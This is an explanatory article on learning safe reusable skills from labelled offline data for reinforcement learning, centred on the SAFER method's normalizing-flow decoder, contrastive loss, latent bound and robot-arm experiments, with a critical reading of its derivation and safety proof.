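# Learning Safe Skills from Labelled Offline Data for Reuse in New Reinforcement Learning Tasks

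## What is a latent skill space, and where do safety labels enter it?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the program that controls a robot arm, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that maps states to actions) to increase the total reward. An agent with no prior knowledge has to try many actions before it finds any that earn a reward, and some of those actions may break things or hurt people.

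Skill learning aims to reduce this search. Before the new task begins, an algorithm extracts reusable pieces of behaviour, called skills, from recordings of earlier behaviour. The agent then learns the new task by choosing among those skills instead of raw motor commands. A latent skill space is a space of vectors, usually written z, in which each vector represents one skill.

The recordings, called offline trajectories, are sequences of states and actions that people, scripts or older agents produced before the new task existed. Some also have safety labels, which mark the steps that broke a safety rule. If the labels can shape the skill space, an agent that picks skills only to earn reward might still behave safely most of the time.

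### A reward for success and no warning of danger

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) motivates the problem with a household robot that has to boil water in a cast-iron pot, clean a dish with a sponge and cut an apple with a knife. The robot can drop the sponge without harm, but dropping the pot while cooking is dangerous. The gripper opens in both cases, so the motion is much the same and only the situation differs. It is hard to write a rule that catches every dangerous use of a pot or a knife, but easy to check whether a task succeeded, for example whether the apple is in two halves.

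In this setting, the agent has recordings from many earlier tasks, labelled for both success and safety violations. On the new task, called the downstream task, it receives only a sparse reward, meaning a signal that depends on whether it has completed the task, with no feedback along the way. It gets no signal when it has done something unsafe.

Formally, the problem is a safety Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state after an action, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a starting state. The safety version adds a violation function ω(s, a), which equals 1 if taking action a in state s is a violation and 0 otherwise. The expected value of ω in a state is the probability that the policy's next action there is a violation. The policy must earn as much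 reward as it can while keeping that probability at or below a tolerance ε, a number between 0 and 1. Every task has its own ω, but the agent cannot learn from it on the new task. In SAFER's training loop, the simulator returns ω after every step, but the learning update uses only the state, the chosen z, the next state and the reward.

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses a slightly different definition, the constrained Markov decision process. In its usual form, which Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, each action has a cost, and the expected sum of discounted costs over a trajectory must stay under a threshold κ. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, are stricter and end a trajectory as soon as any cost occurs. The difference matters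 when reading results, because a policy with a 1% chance of a violation in every state satisfies SAFER's constraint with ε = 0.01 but commits one violation on average over a 100-step task.

### Learning the skills, then choosing among them

The methods share a pipeline with two stages. In the offline stage, a learning algorithm goes through the recordings and fits a decoder, a function that takes the current state s and a latent vector z and returns an action or a short sequence of actions. The decoder's parameters then stay fixed. In the downstream stage, a second and usually simpler policy, the high-level policy, learns the new task by repeating a loop:

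1. The high-level policy reads the state and outputs a vector z.
2. The frozen decoder turns s and z into one or more actions, and the agent carries them out.
3. The environment returns a new state and perhaps a reward.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the high-level policy and leaves the decoder alone.

For the high-level policy, the decoder is part of the environment and the action is z. Most values of z already produce sensible behaviour. A robot arm given random motor commands mostly waves about in the air, but one given random values of z, through a decoder trained on recordings of grasping, tends to reach for objects and so finds the sparse reward far sooner. Slack and colleagues call the decoder "the prior", a term that other authors reserve for a probability distribution over skills, so "decoder" is less confusing.

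### Two ways to build a decoder

A variational autoencoder trains two neural networks together. The encoder compresses a recorded behaviour x into a probability distribution over z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from a sample of that distribution. In the conditional version both networks also see some context y, typically the state. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to the recordings:

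log p(x | y) ≥ E[log p(x | z, y)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | y))

Here q is the encoder's distribution, E is an average over values of z drawn from it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The E term is large when the decoder rebuilds the recorded behaviour accurately. The KL term penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from a reference distribution p(z | y), often a bell curve centred on zero. This penalty concentrates the skills around zero, so a z drawn from the bell curve will usually decode into something that resembles the recordings. Without it, the encoder could scatter skills anywhere, and a randomly chosen z would probably land in a gap between them.

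A normalizing flow uses a single function that runs in both directions. For each state, a = f(z; s) turns every z into exactly one action, and the inverse f⁻¹(a; s) recovers the z from the action. This makes it possible to compute the probability density of any action exactly, using the change-of-variables formula:

p(a | s) = N(f⁻¹(a; s)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(a; s)/∂a|

N is the density of the standard bell curve, so the left-hand factor is larger when the matching z is closer to zero. The determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around that point. Training adjusts f to give the recorded actions high density.

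A toy example shows how this could help with safety. Suppose a gripper's only action is its closing force a, and the flow has the simple form f(z; s) = m(s) + k(s)·z, with k positive. Then z = (a − m)/k and the determinant factor is 1/k. When the gripper holds a hot pot, training might give m = 1 and k = 0.1, so letting go (a = 0) requires z = −10, which is extremely unlikely under the bell curve. When it holds a sponge, training might give m = 0.5 and k = 0.5, so letting go requires only z = −1. The density of letting go is about 0.48 for the sponge and practically zero for the pot. Real flows stack several such shift-and-scale layers, and neural networks compute the shifts and scales.

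In the toy example, letting go of the pot is now very unlikely but still possible. Any flow keeps every action possible, because each action has its own z. A variational autoencoder's latent space may leave some actions out, but there is no particular reason to expect those to be the dangerous ones.

### Three earlier methods that ignored safety

Three groups released skill methods of this kind in October and November 2020. All three aimed to speed up learning, and none used safety labels.

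*Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a flow whose skills each last a single step. The training data came from scripted robot-arm policies with random variation. The researchers kept only the trajectories that ended with a successful grasp or rearrangement of an object, 50,000 in all, each 25 steps long. Success affected training only through this filter, because the flow was trained on camera images and the matching actions, without reward labels. On new tasks with unfamiliar objects, the high-level policy starts out as the same bell curve used to train the flow, so its early attempts look like the recorded behaviour.

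PARROT learned faster than the alternatives on most of the test tasks, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm without recordings made no progress. The most informative comparison replaced the flow with a conditional variational autoencoder, which performed about as well early on but levelled off much sooner. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the flow's invertibility, which in principle lets the policy reach any action and so keep improving beyond the recordings. They concede that actions absent from the training data can have very low probability, so this full control is partly theoretical. Each experiment used only three random seeds, so the smaller differences between methods may not be reliable.

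*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) introduces SPiRL, which defines a skill as a sequence of H actions, with H fixed beforehand. A variational autoencoder compresses each sequence into a vector z of 10 numbers. The decoder takes only z as input, not the state, so a given skill produces the same H actions wherever it starts. Pertsch, Lee and Lim also tried giving the decoder the state and found that downstream learning became less stable.

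SPiRL's main addition is a skill prior, p(z | s), a separate network that learns from the recordings which skills are likely in which states. On the new task, the high-level policy π maximises

E[Σ (r̃(s, z) − α·KL(π(z | s) ‖ p(z | s)))]

where r̃ is the reward summed over the H steps of a skill and α sets how strongly the KL term holds the policy near the skill prior. In one test the recordings showed an agent crossing small random mazes, and the downstream task was a maze four times as large with a reward only at the goal. SPiRL reached the goal and none of the other methods did. A policy that used the same skills without the skill prior failed too, and when Pertsch and colleagues sampled skills uniformly from the space, the agent often ran into walls. A good set of skills was not enough, then; the agent also needed some indication of which ones suited the situation.

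*OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also uses skills that last many steps, ten in most of its experiments. The chosen z stays the same throughout, but the decoder receives the state at each step, so the actions can adjust to what happens. The model is close to a conditional variational autoencoder with an adjustable KL penalty. Ajay and colleagues explain that if a single policy could have produced all the recordings, a standard variational autoencoder can reach its optimum with a decoder that ignores z, which would make every point in the space mean the same thing. A weaker KL penalty pushes the model to give different behaviours different values of z.

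OPAL was mainly a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the task itself from recordings with reward labels and never experiments. In a large simulated maze, it raised the success rate of an existing offline algorithm from 14.9% to 70.3%. The gain disappeared when Ajay and colleagues cut the skills down to one step, so they credit much of the improvement to longer skills, which leave fewer decisions between the start and the reward. However, Pertsch and colleagues found that very long skills slowed learning, because there are more of them to explore.

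| Method | Skill length | Does the decoder read the state? | Does every action have its own z? | Decoder on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARROT | one step | yes | yes | frozen |
| SPiRL | H steps | no | no guarantee | frozen |
| OPAL | usually ten steps | yes, at every step | no guarantee | frozen when the agent experiments, fine-tuned when it learns from recordings |

Skill length affects safety in ways that none of the three papers explores. With one-step skills, the agent reconsiders at every step, and a label on a step applies directly to a single choice. A ten-step skill may be harmless for six steps and cause a violation on the seventh, so someone has to decide how to turn step labels into skill labels. A SPiRL-style skill also runs to its end without checking the state again, so if a person walks into the robot's path on the second step, the remaining actions do not change.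 OPAL's decoder could react to the person, at least if the recordings contained similar encounters. SAFER uses PARROT's one-step flow and adds a second latent vector, the safety variable c, which a network infers from recent states.

Later methods mostly kept the pipeline and changed its parts. The methods that followed SPiRL, as described in *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024), include ASPiRe, which learns separate skill priors from different datasets and weights them, and SkiMo, which plans with a model of where each skill leads.

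### Where the labels can act

Pertsch and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both suggested that learning skills from good recordings might make exploration safer, but Slack and colleagues doubt it. A model trained only on safe behaviour has no information about unsafe behaviour, and deep generative models are known to handle unfamiliar data badly, sometimes giving it a higher likelihood than their training data. On Slack and colleagues' grasping data, PARROT's flow gave high likelihood to many unsafe actions. If this holds more widely, leaving out unsafe recordings is not a substitute for labelling them. There are three natural places for the labels to enter the pipeline.

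One place labels can enter is the decoder's training. SAFER raises the probability of safe recorded actions and lowers that of unsafe ones. Koirala and colleagues instead give each recorded action a weight that grows as its expected future cost falls below what is typical for its state, so the decoder mostly learns to rebuild lower-cost actions. Both methods change which actions each z decodes to, so the high-level policy can maximise its reward without any safety information of its own. In the gripper example, this step would make k small for the pot and leave it large for the sponge. The safety information can also come from people's preferences instead of violation labels. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns latent skills from such preferences and then trains a high-level policy without explicit safety rewards.

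Labels can also limit which z the high-level policy may choose. SAFER uses labelled recordings to set a bound η and keeps every component of z between −η and η, while Koirala and colleagues keep z within a high-probability region of the bell curve. With a bound of 3, the toy gripper could still drop the sponge but could no longer drop the pot. This works only if training has moved the dangerous actions away from the centre. With a decoder trained without labels, the same bound would remove unusual actions, whether or not they were dangerous.

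Finally, labels can train a separate model that scores a skill before the agent executes it. Zhang and Guo add a risk predictor to a SPiRL-type skill model to estimate the chance that a skill started in the current state will lead to a violation within its H steps. Because the scoring happens outside the decoder, it can work with skills learned without labels. Their agent also keeps updating the predictor with violations it observes during the new task. SAFER's agent cannot do this, so the two methods' results are not directly comparable.

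## How does SAFER learn from both safe and unsafe examples?

SAFER, short for "safety skill priors", keeps PARROT's one-step flow as its decoder but trains it differently. PARROT's training raises the probability density of every recorded action, so its data must exclude unsafe actions. SAFER's training also lowers the density of unsafe actions, so it needs both safe and unsafe examples.

This lets people specify a constraint by supplying examples that violate it. Slack and colleagues advise against running an unsafe policy on a real robot to collect these examples. They suggest using existing unsafe recordings or collecting examples in simulation.

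### What safe recordings leave open

Training only on the safe recordings, though simpler, can make unsafe actions likely. Suppose a gripper has to reach past a thin divider, and the safe recordings show it passing 1 cm to the left or 1 cm to the right, equally often. The one-layer flow a = m + k·z fits these recordings best with m = 0 and k = 1. Its density then peaks at a = 0, where the divider stands, at about 0.40, compared with 0.24 at each of the safe positions. A flow with more layers could learn two peaks with a dip between them, but the safe recordings contain no information that the actions in the dip are dangerous.

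*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proves a general version of this point. For any bounded density and any finite set of points outside the training data, there is another density that gives each training example the same value and the outside points arbitrarily high values. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training examples and moves the remaining probability into tiny balls around the outside points. Both densities give the training data the same likelihood, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one the model learns.

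The best-known evidence that real models go wrong in this way comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood it gave to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood, new CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. The model therefore gave a much higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on.

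A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. The effect also appeared in variational autoencoders, in PixelCNN (a model that generates images pixel by pixel) and in RealNVP, the flow design that SAFER uses. It was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the effect to how these flows work. Each layer splits the image in two and predicts one part from the other, and the likelihood is high when the prediction is accurate. A flow can predict a pixel well from its neighbours in almost any natural image, whatever the image shows. When the researchers trained flows on features from an image classifier instead of raw pixels, the flows nearly always assigned a higher likelihood to the familiar data.

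It is unclear how much of this carries over to SAFER. Its flow models the density of an action given an image, not the density of the image, and a robot arm's action is only a handful of numbers, with no neighbouring pixels to exploit. The nearest comparison in Kirichenko and colleagues' paper is probably their test on two tables of physics measurements, with 15 and 50 columns. They trained a flow on one class of events and treated the other class as unfamiliar. The familiar class received higher likelihoods on average, but the two classes overlapped heavily. A randomly chosen familiar event had a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one in between 71% and 88% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. If robot actions behave similarly, a flow trained on safe data would give unsafe actions lower likelihoods on average, but many of them would still receive a high likelihood.

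A model can also assign high density to an action that it rarely produces. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) examine why image models assign high density to unfamiliar images but never generate them. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) They explain that a region can have a very high density and still hold almost no probability if it is thin enough.

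They illustrate this with a mixture of two bell curves in three dimensions. The main one is spread out in two directions and the other in only one. If the spread is 1 in the wide directions and 0.001 in the thin ones, and the model samples from the thinner curve only 1% of the time, the density at that curve's centre is still about ten times the density at the centre of the main one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a related explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, that familiar inputs belong to a model's typical set and not necessarily to its areas of highest density.

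Researchers still treat the problem as open. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that generative models are worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs than models built for the purpose. Several of the explanations also depend on the unfamiliar data being simpler than the training data, according to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), but knocking a box is not clearly simpler than missing it.

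The image literature is therefore a reason to check a flow trained on safe data, but we can't predict the result from it. Slack and colleagues ran this check on held-out grasping data. PARROT's flow gave many unsafe actions a high likelihood, and SAFER's did so for far fewer. This is more relevant than the image results, although it measures likelihood and not how often the agent would choose those actions. The training curves give some evidence of that. PARROT's violations spiked early in training, when its high-level policy was still drawing z from something close to the original bell curve, so at least some of the unsafe actions had a non-negligible probability.

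### Training against bad examples

If the recordings include bad examples, training can lower their likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with images, training a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. They stopped lowering an image's log-likelihood once it fell below a fixed floor. The flow separated the two datasets cleanly, which showed that it could tell them apart but that ordinary training did not make it do so.

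The separation did not extend to other datasets. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, still gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, who lowered the likelihood of TinyImages, a much more varied collection. CIFAR-10 then consistently ended up more likely than the other benchmark datasets. A model seems to learn to avoid the bad examples it is trained on, but to avoid other bad examples only if the training examples are varied enough. For SAFER, the variety of recorded violations may matter as much as their number.

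### The safety variable

A single camera image may not show everything that matters for safety. For example, the gripper can block the view of a box edge that was visible a few steps earlier. SAFER therefore gives the decoder a summary of recent history. At each step, a convolutional network turns each image in a window Λ of recent camera images (16 in the final version) into a vector. A transformer, a type of network designed for sequences, then processes these vectors and outputs a bell-curve distribution q(c | Λ) over the safety variable c, which has eight components in the final version. At the start of an episode, zeros replace the missing images.

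During training, SAFER draws c at random from this distribution. On the new task, SAFER uses its mean, so the same recent images always give the same c. The decoder then computes the action as a = f(z; s, c).

The transformer takes only images as input, not safety labels. The labels affect c indirectly, through the training loss, so the agent can still infer c on a new task that has no safety signal. However, the design does not force c to represent danger. It might equally encode the arm's speed or the object's size, if those help predict the recorded actions. Slack and colleagues hope that in a driving task c would capture the locations of other vehicles, but they do not examine what it encodes in their own experiments.

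For safe actions, the starting point is the same kind of lower bound that trains a variational autoencoder:

E[log p(a | s, c)] − KL(q(c | Λ) ‖ p(c))

Here E averages over values of c drawn from q(c | Λ), p(c) is a fixed reference distribution, and the KL term limits how much information c can carry about the recent past.

### From a chance constraint to a contrastive loss

This bound contains no unsafe actions. To bring them in, Slack and colleagues add a chance constraint, which is a constraint that has to hold with high probability but not always. The problem becomes to maximise

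E[log p(a | s, c)] − KL(q(c | Λ) ‖ p(c)) − λ′ξ

subject to P(p(a_unsafe | s, c) > ε) ≤ ξ

The probability P is over random draws of c. The constraint allows the unsafe action's density to exceed a threshold ε for at most a fraction ξ of those draws. Training also optimizes ξ, with a penalty of λ′ per unit. In the definition of the safety problem, ε was the tolerated chance of a violation, but here it limits a density, which, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1.

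The derivation then has three steps:

1. The best choice of ξ is the smallest one allowed, which is the probability P itself. Substituting it removes the constraint and leaves a penalty of λ′·P(p(a_unsafe | s, c) > ε).
2. This probability is hard to optimise directly. Markov's inequality states that for any quantity X that is never negative, P(X > ε) ≤ E[X]/ε. Replacing the probability with E[p(a_unsafe | s, c)]/ε can only make the penalty larger, so the new objective is a lower bound on the old one. Raising it therefore raises a guaranteed minimum of the original objective.
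3. The ratio λ′/ε becomes a single weight λ, and log p(a_unsafe | s, c) replaces p(a_unsafe | s, c) for numerical stability.

The result is what they call the SAFER contrastive objective:

E[log p(a | s, c) − λ·log p(a_unsafe | s, c)] − KL(q(c | Λ) ‖ p(c))

Slack and colleagues present this as a lower bound on the chance-constrained problem. The first two steps support that claim, but the third does not. Because log p ≤ p − 1 for any positive p, −λ log p is at least as large as −λp + λ. The final objective is therefore an upper bound on the step-2 objective, up to the constant λ, so it could lie above or below the original objective.

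For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and λ′ = 1, so λ = 10, and the unsafe action has density 0.01 for every c. This density is below the threshold, so the original penalty is 0. The Markov version subtracts 0.1, which is slightly pessimistic, as a lower bound should be. The logarithmic version adds 46. This bonus grows without limit as the unsafe density approaches zero, while the original penalty can never fall below 0.

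The training direction is still sensible, because both versions of the objective improve when unsafe actions become less likely. A weighted difference of log-densities is also a reasonable way to separate two groups of examples. But the change removes the link to the chance constraint, so a high score on the final objective does not guarantee that the unsafe density stays below any particular ε.

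### Why the unsafe term can run away

The logarithm also affects training. The penalty λ·p pushes an unsafe action's log-density down less as the action becomes unlikely, whereas λ·log p pushes equally hard however unlikely the action already is. In the one-layer gripper model, suppose the safe closing forces have standard deviation s and the one unsafe force lies a distance u from their mean. If u is more than about s/√λ, the model can improve its score forever by shrinking k towards zero. The unsafe action's log-density then falls so fast that its weighted bonus outweighs the loss on the safe actions, even though the model no longer fits them.

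With λ = 0.0001, the unsafe action would have to be about 100 times further from the mean than the typical safe one. With λ = 0.01, ten times would be enough. A real flow has many more parameters but can fail in a similar way, which probably explains some of the choices in the training recipe. Slack and colleagues tried only two values of λ, 0.0001 and 0.00001, clipped the gradients, and froze the unsafe term if it started to diverge. The floor in the image experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues guards against this failure more predictably, because training stops lowering an example's likelihood once it reaches a level chosen beforehand.

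Because of the freezing, the final decoder depends partly on when the unsafe term began to cause problems. Training may also stop well short of the objective's optimum, but Slack and colleagues' safety proof for the latent bound assumes an optimal decoder.

The chance-constraint interpretation is also hard to take literally because λ is so small. Since λ = λ′/ε and ε is at most 1, λ′ is at most 0.0001. The penalty for violating the constraint for every possible c would then be at most 0.0001 in units of log-density, which is negligible. It seems better to regard SAFER as a contrastive method with a tuned weight.

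The formula compares a safe and an unsafe action in the same state s with the same c, but the training procedure draws safe and unsafe steps in separate batches, so the two actions usually come from different states. Where the recordings contain only an unsafe action for a state, the loss lowers that action's density without specifying which actions should gain density. The network has to learn this from similar states in the safe batch.

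### Forty versions of the game Operation

The experiments use the PyBullet physics simulator and imitate the board game Operation, in which players remove small objects from cavities without touching the sides. Slack and colleagues built 40 tasks, each with an object from PyBullet's library and a container of random height and width generated to fit it. The agent controls a robot arm with five degrees of freedom and a gripper, and it sees 48 × 48 pixel images from a fixed camera. It receives a reward of −1 at every step until it extracts the object and +1 when it succeeds. Touching the container counts as a violation.

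The recordings came from a scripted policy that mostly moves the gripper towards the object, the same one Singh and colleagues used for PARROT. Random noise in the motor commands made the behaviour more varied and presumably produced many of the collisions. The data contained 1,000,000 steps, each labelled for whether it was a violation and whether it belonged to a successful attempt. The evaluation used six of the more complex tasks, all of which also contributed training data.

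On each of these six tasks a high-level policy trained for 50,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The number is low because Slack and colleagues wanted to measure the benefit of the learned skills and not what long training could achieve. SAFER also used a latent bound, set so that at most 15% of the actions within it should be unsafe. There were four comparisons:

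- SAC alone learned from raw motor commands, with no recordings.
- PARROT trained its flow only on safe steps from successful attempts.
- Contextual PARROT added the safety variable to PARROT but not the contrastive loss, so it is SAFER without the unsafe examples.
- Prior Explore used SAFER's trained flow for 90% of its actions and a SAC agent for the rest.

They left out conventional safe reinforcement learning methods because those usually need a safety signal during the new task, and this setting has none.

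The success rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| PARROT | 0.0 | 12.8 | 25.7 | 16.1 | 33.9 | 6.3 |
| Contextual PARROT | 5.0 | 24.2 | 27.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Prior Explore | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| SAFER | 21.0 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 28.1 | 54.4 | 83.3 |

The total violations over the 50,000 steps, with standard deviations, were:

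| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2045 ± 236 | 876 ± 117 | 1055 ± 216 | 2736 ± 147 | 2188 ± 405 | 756 ± 293 |
| PARROT | 6332 ± 3026 | 307 ± 291 | 13 ± 21 | 541 ± 461 | 2414 ± 314 | 932 ± 844 |
| Contextual PARROT | 5929 ± 2964 | 1576 ± 1208 | 1039 ± 777 | 5056 ± 1778 | 2796 ± 624 | 2085 ± 1951 |
| Prior Explore | 6203 ± 551 | 2240 ± 634 | 2867 ± 853 | 4525 ± 826 | 4669 ± 542 | 2596 ± 703 |
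| SAFER | 610 ± 184 | 51 ± 61 | 10 ± 14 | 455 ± 470 | 1707 ± 292 | 7 ± 9 |

SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on all six tasks, but its lead varied widely. Its best result was on Task 6, where it succeeded 83.3% of the time, against 12.0% for the best baseline, and committed 7 violations to PARROT's 932. On Task 3 the success rate more than tripled, but the safety gain was negligible, with 10 violations against PARROT's 13 and standard deviations larger than either mean. The difference in violations on Task 4, 455 against 541, was also well within the spread. SAFER was still fairly unsafe on some tasks, such as Task 5, where it committed 1,707 violations, or about one every 29 steps.

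The table above omits the standard deviations of the success rates, which range from 0.0 to 0.3 in the original. They seem to be fractions, although the success rates are percentages. If so, a standard deviation of 0.2 means 20 percentage points, and many of the success rates are much less certain than they appear.

Violations and success have to be read together. Summed over the six tasks, SAC committed 9,656 violations and PARROT 10,539, but SAC almost never completed a task, and an agent that rarely gets near the box has few chances to hit it. SAFER's total of 2,840 is more impressive because SAFER was reaching into the box and succeeding.

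Prior Explore's results are harder to interpret. Nine out of ten of its actions came from SAFER's flow, yet it had the most violations of any method overall, including 2,596 on Task 6, where SAFER had 7. Some of these violations may have come from the SAC agent's share of the actions. SAFER's low count could also be largely due to the latent bound, or to a high-level policy that quickly learned to extract objects cleanly. Slack and colleagues describe the bound only for SAFER and do not say whether Prior Explore or the PARROT baselines had one. Training the decoder on unsafe examples is therefore only one possible reason for the difference.

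### Which part of the method does the work?

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, help show which parts matter. When Slack and colleagues trained SAFER on the contrastive objective without the safety variable, its success rate never exceeded 10% on Tasks 2 and 5, and violations were high. They say the full method succeeds at least 60% of the time on both tasks, but their own results table gives 54.4% on Task 5, which is still far above 10%.

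Together with the two PARROT baselines, this ablation covers every combination of the safety variable and the contrastive loss on those two tasks:

| | Success on Task 2 | Success on Task 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (PARROT) | 12.8% | 33.9% |
| Safety variable only (Contextual PARROT) | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| Contrastive loss only | never above 10% | never above 10% |
| Both (SAFER) | 87.4% | 54.4% |

On its own, the safety variable improved success on one task and hurt it on the other, and the contrastive loss without it did worse than plain PARROT. Slack and colleagues conclude that the safety variable is crucial. One possible reason is that a single image often cannot show whether a movement will hit the box, so nearly identical images and actions appear with both safe and unsafe labels. The contrastive loss would then make useful actions less likely along with dangerous ones, and the recent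 history in c could help to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a comparison on two tasks cannot settle it.

Another ablation treated c as an ordinary vector, with no probability distribution and no KL term. Training diverged quickly, even after a sweep over the number of flow layers, the learning rate, λ and the size of the networks. This fits with the unsafe term's tendency to push the unsafe densities down indefinitely. Without the KL term, nothing limits the size of c or the information it carries, which gives the model another way to do this. The Adam optimiser sometimes diverged in the full method too, so the final version uses gradient descent with momentum. A c of eight components also trained more stably than larger ones.

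The last ablation tests whether SAFER does better simply because it sees more data. Slack and colleagues retrained PARROT on successful attempts with the unsafe steps left in. Its success rates fell and its violations per step rose. PARROT's training can only make recorded actions more likely, so it learned to imitate the unsafe steps too. Unsafe data is useful when the loss discourages the unsafe actions.

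### Standing of the evidence

Slack and colleagues presented SAFER at a 2022 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Workshop papers often report early work and usually get lighter review, which may explain why the faulty last step in the derivation and the 60% figure remained in the paper.

The results come from one research group and one family of simulated tasks, and there seems to be no well-known independent replication. Later skill-based work does not necessarily fill this gap. Zhang and Guo report outperforming Recovery RL, CPQ and SMBPO, three safe reinforcement learning methods that do not use learned skills, but do not list SAFER among them.

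## Does limiting the latent space guarantee safe actions?

SAFER's training makes unsafe actions unlikely but not impossible, so the high-level policy could still choose them. Slack and colleagues claim that a suitable latent bound η, which limits the size of each component of z, prevents the policy from choosing any unsafe action.

### The proposition and its proof

Their proposition states that some η exists for which every z within the bound decodes to a safe action, in every state s and for every value of the safety variable c:

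ω(s, f(z; s, c)) = 0 for all z in (−η, η), all s and all c

If this is true, a high-level policy that respects the bound commits no violations, whatever reward it pursues. The proposition has two assumptions:

- Every state has at least one safe action.
- The trained model is optimal for the contrastive objective, so that in every state it gives every safe action a much higher log-likelihood than every unsafe one.

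The proof is a sketch with three steps:

1. The latent vectors follow a standard bell curve, so a z closer to zero is more likely.
2. By assumption, safe actions are much more likely than unsafe ones.
3. The flow is invertible, so each action has exactly one z. The unsafe actions must therefore have a z much further from zero than the safe ones, and some finite η separates the two groups.

The ranking assumption is hard to satisfy because a flow's density changes smoothly with the action. Two almost identical actions on either side of the border between safe and unsafe closing forces have almost identical densities, so the safe one can't be much more likely than the unsafe one. Taken literally, the assumption fails in any state where safe and unsafe actions meet. It could hold for the recorded actions alone, if none of them lie close to the border. But in the held-out test, SAFER reduced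 the number of unsafe actions with a high likelihood without eliminating them.

### Setting the bound from labelled data

The proposition says that η exists but not how large it is. Slack and colleagues estimate it from the labelled recordings:

1. Start with a large bound.
2. For each recorded step, safe or unsafe, compute the mean of c from the recent images and run the flow backwards to find the action's z. Keep the steps whose z lies within the current bound.
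3. Draw a sample of these steps with the desired mix, for example 85% safe and 15% unsafe.
4. Set η to the largest absolute value of any component of z in the sample.
5. Repeat until the procedure converges.

If the unsafe steps lie further out than the safe ones, each round drops some of the outermost unsafe steps and the bound shrinks. If they are mixed, the bound shrinks only when the random draw misses the outermost steps. It would be simpler to sort the steps by their largest component and choose the widest bound that contains an acceptable share of unsafe steps.

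The resulting percentage describes the recorded actions within the bound, so it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in the dataset. Suppose a bound contains 850 safe actions and 150 unsafe ones, or 15% unsafe. If the dataset had included twice as many unsafe examples of the same kind, the same decoder and bound would give 300 unsafe actions out of 1,150, or 26%. The percentage also pools all states and tasks, so an average of 15% could include a few states where every permitted action is unsafe. The constraint in the safety Markov decision process applies to each state separately, so a pooled figure can't show that the agent meets it.

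Slack and colleagues tested the procedure by computing bounds for targets of 0%, 15%, 30% and 45% unsafe actions. They then sampled random actions from SAFER on the evaluation tasks and measured the percentage that were unsafe in each rollout. They conclude that the bounds are well calibrated, meaning that the measured percentage should stay below the target. However, all the evaluation tasks had contributed recordings, so the test doesn't show whether a bound holds on an unfamiliar task.

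Slack and colleagues also varied the bound on Task 5 and measured success and violations at the end of training. The best balance was near 15% unsafe actions, the setting they used in their main experiments. Tighter bounds reduced violations but also success, which they attribute to a lack of exploration. This makes sense because when η is tiny, every permitted z is close to zero and decodes to nearly the same action, so the high-level policy has almost nothing to choose between. If the proposition's η were large enough to be useful, there would be no reason to accept 15% unsafe actions.

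### A likely action can have a large z

The third step of the proof treats a high likelihood and a small z as the same thing. The likelihood also depends on the determinant in the change-of-variables formula, J(a) = |det ∂f⁻¹/∂a|. For a safe action a₁ with latent vector z₁ and an unsafe action a₂ with latent vector z₂, the formula gives

‖z₂‖² − ‖z₁‖² = 2·[log p(a₁) − log p(a₂)] − 2·[log J(a₁) − log J(a₂)]

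The unsafe action is further from zero only if the safe action's advantage in log-likelihood is larger than its advantage in log J. In the one-layer gripper flow, J is the same for every action in a given state, so the argument works. The layers of SAFER's real NVP flow scale some components of the action by amounts that depend on the other components, so J varies from action to action and the argument can fail.

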